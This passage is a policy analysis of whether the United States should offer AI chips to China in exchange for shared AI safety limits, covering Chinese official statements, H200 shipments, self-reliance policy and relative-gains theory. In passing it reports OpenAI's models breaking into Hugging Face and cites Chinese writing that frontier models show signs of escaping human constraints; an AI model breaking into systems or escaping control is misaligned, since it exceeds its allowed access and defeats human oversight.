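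Sheehan's own objection is that making AI safe takes a sustained desire to solve the problem, and that a half-hearted concession to another country won't do it. If chips are all that Chinese officials want to discuss, he would walk away. His argument is convincing for tests, because a developer that tests only to get chips has an incentive to choose easy ones. It is less convincing for a compute cap, which works whether or not the developer believes in it, as long as inspectors can count the compute.

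### How Beijing answered the calls to slow down

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about it. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that "will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). State media were harsher. In the Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quoted experts who saw no real difference between the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who did not, because both wanted to contain China.

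Many Americans took this as a rejection of any cooperation. Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, disagree. They point out that Altman, Anthropic executives and more than a thousand employees of AI companies had already said in June and July that safety might require a slower pace. Chinese newspapers covered those statements, but the government did not respond. Amodei's essay also called for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, and described the Chinese Communist Party as the main authoritarian rival. The official replies dealt mostly with those points and hardly touched on pacing.

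The comparison suggests that Guo's remark is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a proposal that bound both countries equally and left out the chip controls. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Amodei's essay attracted more attention everywhere.

Chinese state media had expressed the same suspicion before the talks. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Washington has for years justified blacklists and export controls on national security grounds, so Chinese officials have an obvious reason to fear that it will use AI safety in the same way. In a post, CCTV asked why the United States should want China to restrict models before investigating Anthropic and subjecting the company to outside audits itself. The Center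 for American Progress mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could do serious harm, which is closer to common limits than anything the Foreign Ministry has said about Amodei.

In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a stronger warning about the danger, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), under the name Qing Yuan (2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also wrote that no single country could control such risks.

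According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), Sheehan considers the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post notes that the article does not call for slowing down and may express the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

Chinese officials usually say that China can have both speed and safety. Xi told the World AI Conference in July that AI should run fast and steadily, like a fine horse. Two days later, a commentary on the *Qiushi* website explained that AI would stagnate without speed and become reckless without steadiness (Qiushi's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026)). After OpenAI's models broke into the company Hugging Face that month, Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets out of Control?"), also for the *Qiushi* website, called loss of control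 a real risk and blamed America's neglect of safety. But Zhong insisted that refusing to develop AI was never the answer.

These articles fit well with parallel action, since a government that fears losing control of AI has its own reasons to want safeguards. They give less reason to hope for a cap.

### Whether chips are Beijing's price

In their main statements of 2026, Chinese officials do not say they would accept common limits if Washington lifted its chip controls. Beijing constantly objects to the controls, but it mostly presents them as a wrong that the United States should correct without getting anything in return.

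In a typical speech in July, Xi asked the world to keep AI under human control and, separately, opposed "overstretching the national security concept". He offered neither in exchange for the other. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that looser chip controls were one of Xi's top requests at the September summit. Standing beside Trump, Xi also said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, and he again attached no condition about chips.

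China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in Shanghai in July 2025, follows the same pattern. It calls for risk assessment, testing and sharing information about threats, and also for open cooperation and for computing infrastructure in developing countries. The plan presents all of these as things the world should do together, and does not make the safety measures depend on the rest.

Qing Yuan comes closest to setting a condition. Writing in *Qiushi*, Qing Yuan complains of repeated rounds of unilateral export controls and says they have worn down trust between the major powers, making it hard to cooperate on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. On this account, the controls hinder safety work, and lifting them would make joint work easier. But Qing Yuan does not promise that China would then accept a cap. Chinese delegates in Geneva also objected to American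 restrictions on Chinese AI, by their government's account, without proposing a trade.

Governments friendly to China repeat the complaint. Pakistan helped found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 member countries. Pakistan's foreign minister told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

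Beijing sees the chip controls mainly as a grievance separate from safety, and thinks it is owed relief. This makes it awkward for the United States to offer chips in exchange for a training cap. Chinese officials might see the offer as a demand for concessions in return for something the United States should not have withheld.

Treating access to chips as a right does not rule out a deal. China also saw the money for the ozone treaty as something rich countries owed, yet accepted it with conditions. Governments often demand something as a right and still settle for it on terms, and Beijing's public statements about chips may not reflect the terms it would accept. But in 1989 China had said openly that it would sign the ozone treaty if it got the money, and Chinese officials have made no comparable offer on AI.

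### What Chinese scholars and companies think

Outside the government, Sheehan and Zhuang found more scepticism about pacing than outright rejection. Some sceptics distrust Amodei's motives and others doubt that a slowdown is feasible, both of which are also common objections in America. Some influential members of China's AI policy community told them privately that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response. These private conversations are hard to check, and people who talk to foreign researchers about AI safety are probably more worried than their colleagues.

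In public, several senior advisers put development first. On 2 December, at a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" (Faisal, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, 2026). He would restrict only systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, preferred to let evidence and the market determine the speed of development, with strict safety requirements like those for airlines. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University was more cautious, warning that developers might not know in advance when a model would break the limits they had set for it.

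Other Chinese scientists are as blunt about the danger as their Western counterparts. Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University, told a Beijing conference in July that the risk of AI replacing people and causing human extinction had always existed, and that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI (Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在*, 2026). In April Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, signed a statement in London with Yoshua Bengio and other scientists. The signatories warned that within a year people with little technical skill might be able to carry out some cyberattacks that now require a state (Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). They asked governments to cooperate against such attacks and against the misuse of biology. Many countries could do this without slowing their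 AI developers.

Chinese companies are moving towards the kind of AI that worries Amodei most. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". The LessWrong post reports an impression that Chinese companies now expect AI to match people but do not yet take seriously that it might far surpass them. If so, they would see less need for a cap than an American lab does. Gao's exception might still matter, because a model that trains itself could come close to the systems he would restrict.

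### What Chinese developers have accepted without payment

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models before release to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and research the safety of frontier AI. Zhipu had already signed the international commitments made in Seoul that May, under which companies were to publish the level of risk at which they would stop developing a model.

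More detailed frameworks followed in 2025. In July the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published one for frontier risks, with "yellow lines" that give early warning of a dangerous capability and "red lines" that a developer should not cross. In September a Chinese standards body issued a new version of the national AI safety framework, which covers the risk that people lose control of AI.

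The companies received no chips or money for any of this, but they have often done less than they promised. Zhipu did not publish its risk levels by the deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. Thorbecke writes that Concordia found only five of the ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any release over the past year. That figure is a rough guide, because a company may test without publishing, and another may count as reporting because it published results for a single model.

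The record supports both sides of the argument about payment. Washington would be foolish to pay Chinese companies for promises they have already made, but it might benefit from paying for published results, which half of the companies do not yet provide. Beijing could also make publication compulsory. It already requires companies to register and test their models, and Thorbecke thinks it should demand more from its own industry before it helps write global rules.

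How much Beijing demands of its AI companies seems to depend partly on how far behind it thinks China is. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which the balance between control and growth shifts with the leadership's view of China's technological and economic position. Regulators tightened controls around 2021, when Chinese technology looked strong, and loosened them after ChatGPT showed that the country was behind. An advocate of side-payments might cite this as support, because regulators might ask more of Chinese companies if the country had more chips and they felt more confident, though the companies' models would also be more capable.

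### The reply from supporters of linkage

People who want to trade chips for limits can accept most of the case for parallel action and still argue that it doesn't go far enough. A country will adopt a safeguard on its own only if the benefits to it outweigh the drawbacks. Incident reports and tests for biological weapons probably meet that condition, but a cap that keeps Chinese developers in second place probably does not.

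The earlier formula shows where each approach runs out. China gained 10 from its own restraint and valued matching American limits at 50. With those numbers it would adopt a safeguard costing 8 without any agreement. It would accept one costing 40 if the United States accepted the same, since the two gains add up to 60. One that cost 100 would need a payment of more than 40 as well. (In reality both gains would differ from one safeguard to the next.)

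MacCarthy and Schonander's strict form of parallel action rules out mutual promises as well as payment, because neither country may make its action conditional on the other's. Mutual promises without payment could be valuable, and Washington would not have to give up any chips for them. McGuire's version, which includes mutual constraints but excludes discussion of export controls, would still allow them.

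Developers sometimes hold back voluntarily, even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Amodei revealed on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security, and Altman said that OpenAI had slowed down "at a real competitive cost", as Faisal reports. But these companies could give up some of their lead, while a Chinese developer that delayed training for six weeks would fall further behind.

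Full compensation for giving up the race could be enormous. An article in Lawfare proposes that the two countries build advanced AI in a joint laboratory, with one base model and a separate version for each. They would need roughly equal compute to run it, since a country gains little from the best model if its rival can run 10,000 times as many copies. If the United States now has nine times as much of that compute as China, which is Parrack's estimate for AI compute in general, it would have to hand over about 44% of its share. Few supporters of a chip deal want to transfer anywhere near that much, but the calculation shows why some H200 licences might not be enough to secure a strict and lasting cap.

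It may also be impractical to keep chips out of negotiations. Xi asks for them at summits, and Trump likes to bargain. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* suggests that Trump's transactional approach might open unexpected ways to cooperate on shared risks. If he is going to relax chip controls in exchange for concessions on soybeans or rare earths anyway, supporters of linkage would rather he got a safety commitment in return.

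Sheehan admits that parallel action may not be enough and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. A sensible approach would start with what each side will do without payment, and then consider paying only for stricter limits. By then American negotiators would know more about which tests Chinese developers run voluntarily, and would be less likely to pay for them. That advantage would shrink if Beijing expected payment and withheld some safeguards until bargaining began.

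## Whether Beijing wants American chips

Access to American chips works as an incentive only if the recipient values it. In 2025 and 2026 Beijing repeatedly kept Chinese companies from buying chips that Washington was willing to sell them, so an offer of more chips might be worth less to Beijing than to Chinese AI labs.

### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 in 2023 to stay within American export limits. The chip has too little processing power to train large models well, but it has plenty of fast memory, which suits it to inference (running a finished model for users). The Trump administration blocked it in April 2025 and agreed to license it in July. According to Rhodium Group, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack".

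Chinese officials reacted within weeks. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a back door that would let someone track the chip or switch it off. Nvidia denied it. In August officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that in September the regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China.

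The government went further with data centres that receive state money. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new ones could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide case by case on the rest. The guidance did not cover data centres that Alibaba or ByteDance built with their own money.

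Trump approved sales of the much stronger H200 a month later. In *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, Phillips-Robins (2025) expected many Chinese buyers to want the chips and Beijing to put up some resistance. The Ministry of State Security was reportedly already considering whether to make buyers explain why Huawei's chips would not meet their needs.

Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) puts the limit at 75,000 chips per company, while *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), citing the Financial Times, puts it at 100,000. Ten companies could therefore buy up to 750,000 chips under the first limit or a million under the second.

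In July the Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000. By then Chinese regulators were approving imports case by case but wanted companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

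The regulators suggested Hong Kong, which lies outside the mainland's customs border. About 600,000 H200s were in storage there by early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Hong Kong doesn't have the electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, they would need 900 megawatts, roughly the output of a large power station.

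The figure of 600,000 may be too high, though. It comes from two anonymous sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. On 17 November the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. At around $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips. Kessler's testimony makes large deliveries before July unlikely. Some chips may have gone through server makers, so that Nvidia counted the sales elsewhere, but such sales would have to account for most of the stockpile.

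Kress also said that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Three days later Treasury Secretary Bessent blamed the low sales on a "paucity of orders" from Chinese companies trying to build up their own chip industry. His explanation is misleading about demand, because even if the stockpile is closer to 80,000 than to 600,000, Chinese companies wanted more H200s than their government would let into the mainland.

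### What the self-reliance policy commits Beijing to

China has a declared policy of technological self-reliance, which means replacing foreign suppliers of key technologies, including AI chips, with domestic ones. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to concentrate on mastering high-end chips. That October, the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030), in which it made a large increase in scientific and technological self-reliance one of the main goals. It also called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in a list of technologies that begins with integrated circuits and includes basic software and advanced materials.

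The Chinese government has invested heavily in its domestic chip industry. In May 2024 it set up the third phase of its national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), about as much as the first two phases combined. The fund buys stakes in chipmakers and in the companies that supply them with machines and materials.

These policies commit Beijing to building a domestic industry and finding customers for it, but they don't set a date by which Chinese companies must stop buying foreign chips. In practice, according to Phillips-Robins, companies have to keep using Huawei's products, and foreign chips fill the remaining gap.

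Beijing wants the gap to shrink. Under what officials call "autonomous and controllable" criteria, the government identifies technologies in which it wants to be self-reliant and restricts foreign products as domestic makers prove able to replace them. It can also restrict them through data-security rules or energy standards. According to Rhodium, a 2024 energy-efficiency rule technically barred new H20 installations even before the regulator summoned Nvidia. Beijing could therefore approve H200 imports in 2027 and forbid them in 2029 without changing its policy. Because it plans to need foreign chips less over time, it would value a ten-year promise of chips at much less than ten times one year's supply.

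Relaxing American controls would probably not persuade Beijing to give up the policy either. Chinese companies have learned since 2022 that Washington can cut them off, so they would keep investing in alternatives. Rhodium adds that Beijing would have another reason to keep the policy if Washington let Nvidia sell whatever it takes to compete with Huawei, because each improvement in Huawei's chips would also get China access to better Nvidia chips.

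### What Chinese factories can supply

Huawei designs its Ascend chips, and the Chinese company SMIC manufactures them. Phillips-Robins put Nvidia's H200 about 30% ahead of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip at the end of 2025. The former official David Feith estimated that Nvidia is five to eight times ahead, which is compatible with the 30% figure because he was referring to Nvidia's newest chips.

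Huawei had expected to match Nvidia's H200, released in March 2024, with its Ascend 960 in late 2027. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought the training version of that chip forward by three quarters. Based on the original schedule, that would mean early 2027. Peddie cautions that some of Huawei's numbers still need to be confirmed by a datasheet. If the chip arrives on time and performs as promised, Huawei will be about three years behind Nvidia in design.

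Production is harder to estimate. In mid-2025 internal US government figures put Huawei's capacity for that year at 200,000 Ascend chips, while other estimates reached 700,000 or more. Much of the difference arises because the higher estimates include chips built from a stock of processors that TSMC made in Taiwan. Huawei had obtained these through two little-known Chinese design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir, in breach of American controls. The higher estimates may be right about how many chips Huawei could deliver in 2025, but they overstate how many China could make without TSMC.

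Even 700,000 would have been less than a fifth of the newer Blackwell chips Nvidia had shipped by July of that year, which Rhodium put at more than 3.6 million. Phillips-Robins cites public estimates that American companies would produce at least 20 times as many chips as Chinese ones in 2025, adjusted for performance, and at least 50 times as many in 2026.

The 50 to 1 ratio is much higher than Parrack's estimate that America has nine times China's compute, or Rhodium's of six to one for 2027, because it covers only a year's production of chips, while Parrack and Rhodium count the compute that each country's companies can use. For China this includes Nvidia chips that companies imported before the controls or smuggled in later, and Rhodium also counts those they rent abroad. If Chinese factories make so little but Chinese companies have a sixth or a ninth of American compute, much of it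 must come from American-designed chips.

Memory is another bottleneck. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. No Chinese company yet makes this memory in volume, according to Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*. Huawei nevertheless sells chips with its own high-bandwidth memory and has not named a source for it. Huawei may be using foreign memory that China stockpiled before the controls tightened, in which case its output will fall when the stockpile runs out. If it instead has a working domestic supplier, one of the main limits on Chinese production may soon ease.

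Huawei could have nearly all the AI chip sales in China and still leave its customers short of compute, because both governments have kept most of Nvidia's products out of the market. Huawei admitted at its September conference that it could not make enough chips to meet demand. Market share is therefore weak evidence that China has solved its chip problem, as some headlines suggest. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast by analysts, and Huawei's Eric Xu says that Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)).

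Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind". This is fair for manufacturing, where China lacks the best chipmaking machines and a large supply of high-bandwidth memory. It is less clearly true of design, if Huawei keeps to its schedule. Bessent was also defending the administration's chip policy at the time, and that policy looks safer if China is far behind.

### What the labs want

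Chinese AI companies have complained for years about their lack of chips. In July 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because it could not get enough AI chips. Alibaba said the same month that it could not install servers fast enough to keep up with customers. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount of compute to research.

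Chinese companies have reasons to exaggerate a chip shortage, since it can excuse a weaker model or a missed target, but they have also been willing to pay for scarce chips. By October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules. At list price the cards would cost over $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 each.

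Prices on China's unofficial market give a rough idea of what the better chips are worth. At the end of October a seller offered a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000 and three times the price a year earlier. The increase alone comes to about $75,000 per chip. For a company that would otherwise buy on this market, permission to import 10,000 H200s at the old price would be worth some $750 million. (A large legal shipment would bring the market price down, so the permission would be worth less if many companies got it.)

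AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that traders began stockpiling restricted chips in November because they feared an American crackdown on smuggling. Buyers also include a Chinese university with close ties to the military, which bought H200s in October despite being on an American export blacklist.

Many companies have also gone abroad for compute. ByteDance's TikTok won approval this year for a $24.8 billion project in Thailand, and the cloud businesses of Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei have set up there too. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* quotes an industry expert who says companies pursue such projects to meet strong demand from local online shopping and to get around the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China. Total investment is therefore a poor measure of how much AI training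 Chinese companies do there. The Institute for Progress's forecast of nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 is probably a better guide, though it predates the American rule on remote access.

Companies were worried about losing this compute even before that rule. In early November, a large Chinese cloud company discussed whether to reserve Nvidia capacity overseas, and smaller labs considered approaching providers in Southeast Asia.

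The rule soon caused trouble for these data centres. An industry insider told Yicai on 28 November that Nvidia would temporarily stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. One company with a data centre in Malaysia and many Chinese customers tried to extend its loans, but the lenders delayed. The insider expected China to build new computing centres with domestic servers the following year, even if that was slower and less profitable, because no large internet company dared to fall behind.

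### Why the state holds them back

The labs want the best chips they can get now, and the government wants China to be able to do without American chips. These goals seem to conflict little at present. Huawei already sells all the chips it can make, so importing an H200 does not reduce its sales today.

Nvidia's software is a bigger threat to Huawei. Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia's CUDA system and would have to adapt them to CANN, Huawei's newer alternative. Engineers who stay with CUDA don't find and report faults in CANN. Huawei is reportedly working on software that would let CUDA programs run on its Ascend chips, but until that works well, Beijing has a reason to ration Nvidia's products.

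The rationing fits this concern. According to a July report in The Information, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but that they should use Chinese chips first for inference. Weaker chips hurt a lab most in training. Inference is usually easier to move to other hardware, and it will give Huawei a large market as the number of users grows.

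Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. The Institute for Progress had expected China to buy more than 2 million in a year if neither government set a limit, so Beijing would be letting in less than a tenth of that number.

An American negotiator should therefore value an offer of chips differently from a Chinese lab. If b is what the chips are worth to the labs and d the harm they do to China's effort to build its own industry, the payment is worth

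p = b − d

to Beijing. Suppose a shipment is worth 60 to the labs but sets domestic chipmaking back by 30. Beijing would count it as 30. In the earlier example, China needed a payment of more than 40 to accept a strict limit. This shipment would not be enough, even though every Chinese lab would be delighted to have it.

### Two explanations of the refusals

The National Interest argued in December 2025 that China didn't even want the H200. If that is right and China can manage without American chips, it has little reason to limit its AI developers in return for more of them. The other explanation is that Beijing does want American chips, especially better ones, but only on terms that protect Huawei and other domestic makers. The two explanations lead to different expectations about what Beijing would do with other offers:

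| Offer | If China no longer needs American chips | If it wants better chips but protects its own makers | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer chips | It turns them down too | It accepts a limited number, mainly for training | No licensed sales; buyers pay high prices for smuggled ones |
| Rented compute abroad | It hardly cares | It welcomes it, since domestic makers keep their home market | Officials prefer H200s outside the mainland and object to the US rule |
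| Chipmaking equipment | It has only a modest interest | It wants this most of all | Advanced factories still use foreign machines |

The evidence on newer chips comes from private buyers. At the end of October, Blackwell servers cost more than 20 million yuan on the unofficial market, over three times as much as H200 servers. Part of this price reflects the risk of smuggling, but the buyers clearly did not think Chinese chips were an adequate substitute. Their government might disagree, but it has never had to decide on a large legal shipment of Blackwells, so nobody knows whether it would ration them as strictly.

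Rented compute provides better evidence about the government itself. Officials told ByteDance to keep its H200s abroad, which they would not have done if they thought Chinese labs should stop using Nvidia chips. Beijing seems to mind much less when Chinese models train on American chips in another country than when those chips fill data centres in China. China's Commerce Ministry also protested against the November rule, which cut off access to chips that never enter China.

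The US government would rather license H200s for Shanghai than for a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia, while the Chinese government would rather have the chips in Malaysia. Hong Kong satisfies both governments because American export rules treat it as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes, while Chinese customs treats it as separate from the mainland. This may be why so many chips have ended up in Hong Kong, even though it cannot power them.

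Demand for chipmaking equipment is the weakest test of whether Beijing wants American chips, because even a country with enough chips might want machines to make better ones. But China seems to need the machines. SMIC relies on the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron to service the ones it uses for advanced chips. American and Dutch controls block sales of some of ASML's machines only to certain Chinese companies. Buying more of these machines would help China produce its own chips, which fits the self-reliance policy far better than buying H200s. But it would also take business from Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC, so Beijing might ration this equipment too.

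On balance, the evidence suggests that Beijing wants better chips on its own terms. It let in batches of 10,000 American chips for its leading companies and asked for looser controls at the September summit, and it would have done neither if it had no need for the chips. Its restrictions could partly be a bargaining tactic, since Beijing might be offered Blackwell chips next if it looks indifferent to the H200, but that would also mean it wants American chips.

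Security fears probably play a part too. The regulator's questions about a back door in the H20 may have been a pretext, but it is reasonable to think that someone could switch off a chip remotely. Belfield proposed chips that need a regularly renewed certificate. These would suit an American negotiator who wanted to enforce a limit on training, but they would also confirm the Chinese regulator's stated fear, so Beijing would concede less to get them than to get ordinary chips.

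### How the value of the offer changes

The H200 is losing its value as an incentive. It is already more than two years old, and if Huawei matches it in early 2027, Chinese labs will want it mainly because Huawei can't make enough chips. By 2029 Chinese factories may be making enough. Blackwell chips would keep their value for longer, but Washington could ask for more in return for either chip in 2027 than in 2029.

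For now, the remote-access rule has the opposite effect. If many data centres abroad fail to get a licence by the February deadline, the labs will lose compute long before domestic factories can replace it, and an offer of chips, or of permission to rent again, will be worth more to them. In the earlier example, the shipment's value to the labs might rise from 60 to 80. Beijing would then value it at 50, which would be enough to secure agreement to the limit.

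But the rule also reminds Beijing how easily Washington can take compute away. Officials may decide that relying on American chips is riskier than they had thought and do more to protect Huawei. If they then put the harm from the shipment at 45 instead of 30, its value to them would fall to 35, which is again too little. Still, the labs will feel the loss of rented compute within months, while orders for domestic servers may take years to produce a strong industry. An offer in the first half of 2027 would therefore reach Beijing when Chinese companies were pressing hardest for relief.

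Rented compute might therefore be the easiest thing to offer, because it suits Beijing's wish to keep Nvidia out of its home market. Chipmaking equipment would hold its value longest, since a machine installed in 2027 could still be making Chinese chips in the 2030s, but Washington is least likely to sell it. Rhodium distinguishes between controls that American officials have used for bargaining, such as those on chip-design software, and controls on chipmaking equipment, which are meant to hold back China's industry permanently.

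## Whether paying in chips would shift power between the two countries

If Beijing does want better chips, the main objection to offering them comes from the American side. Chips that persuaded China to accept limits would also strengthen its AI developers, and through them its economy and armed forces. Washington might get the limits it wanted but face a more powerful rival. Scholars of international relations call this a problem of relative gains, meaning what one side gains compared with its rival.

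### When relative gains block cooperation

Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) is the classic statement of why states worry about their partners' gains. No world government protects states from each other, so each has to worry about what a partner might later do with its new strength. Grieco concluded that a state will stay out of an agreement, leave it or limit its participation if it expects its partners to gain more, even when it would gain a lot itself. An agreement could therefore fail even if every state trusted the others to keep it.

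He also wrote this as a formula. If V is a state's own gain and W its partner's, the state values the agreement at

U = V − k(W − V)

where k measures how much the gap bothers it. Grieco thought k was above zero even between allies. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, noticed that the formula is less pessimistic than Grieco's argument. Suppose a state gains 25, its partner gains 60, and k is 0.7. The agreement is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 to the state, so it joins although it gains less than half as much.

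Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignored what would happen without an agreement. A state will accept an ally's much larger gains if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. Many supporters of limits think AI that escapes human control would threaten both countries in this way. If so, Washington should compare a deal with the dangers of an unlimited race rather than with today's balance of power.

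Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern about relative gains hinders cooperation most between two states and much less when there are more competitors. Suppose each state subtracts the average gain of its rivals from its own. If there are only two states and both gain 3, each ends up with zero. If there are four and only two of them make a deal, each of those two gains 3 while its rivals gain 1 on average, which leaves it 2 ahead. AI is close to the two-state case, since the United States and China together have 89% of the world's compute, according to RAND's 2025 figures.

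Snidal added that relative gains matter much less unless the situation is already a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Tests for biological weapons probably don't fit that description, because a country benefits from testing its own models even if its rival doesn't. A strict cap on training fits better, since each country might prefer to keep training while the other stopped.

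Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern about relative gains to the constraints they face rather than to what they want. A state has to worry about its rival's gain when the rival could turn that gain into force against it. If using force would do the user more harm than good, the same two states can accept unequal gains. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, thinks Powell showed that the whole debate had mistaken an effect for a cause, because how much a state cares about relative gains depends on how threatened it is.

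Miller also shows why the prospect of future dealings may not help. In his example, two players who defect for three rounds lose 15 each, while two who cooperate lose only 3, so both have a reason to cooperate. But if one player can eliminate the other in the first round, there are no later rounds in which to benefit from cooperating. Nobody knows whether a lead in AI could give a country that kind of power. Officials who believe it could will care about relative gains much more than officials who expect AI to spread gradually through the economy.

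Grieco, Powell and Snidal answered one another in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons states are sensitive to gaps in gains, and he accused Snidal of assuming the problem away. Snidal offered another proof that the problem shrinks as the number of states grows.

Public opinion might be one of the reasons Powell left out. In *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, Yeung and Quek ran a survey experiment during the US-China trade war. They found that when both countries stood to gain from trade, people wanted their own to gain more. A president who paid China in chips would have to defend the deal to such voters even if the Pentagon saw no danger in it.

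### A worked example

Suppose common limits bring the United States a benefit of 10, and bring China a benefit of 4 and a loss of 8. These numbers are invented and separate from those in earlier examples. China would be 4 worse off if it joined, so it refuses unless somebody compensates it.

Each side values a deal at its own gain minus k times the other's gain, with k between 0 and 1. (This is Grieco's formula on a different scale. A k of 1 in his version corresponds to 0.5 here, and a k of 9 to 0.9.) If the United States pays x in cash, it gains 10 − x and China gains x − 4. The total is 6 whatever the payment, and the two governments only have to agree on how to split it. China accepts if

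x − 4 ≥ k(10 − x)

and the United States accepts if

10 − x ≥ k(x − 4)

Solving both for x gives a range of acceptable payments with a width of 6(1 − k)/(1 + k):

| k | Least China accepts | Most the United States pays | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.84 | 7.16 | about 0.3 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Rivalry increases the payment China wants, because it seeks compensation for the American gain as well as for its own loss. Rivalry also pushes both sides towards an equal split. At k = 0.9 a deal is still possible, but the negotiators would probably fail to reach it because neither side knows exactly what the limits are worth to the other.

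If the United States pays in chips, each unit of value to China reduces American security by d units. (The previous section used d for a different quantity, the harm to China's chip industry.) The American gain becomes 10 − dx, where x is the value of the chips to China, and the two countries' combined gain is no longer fixed.

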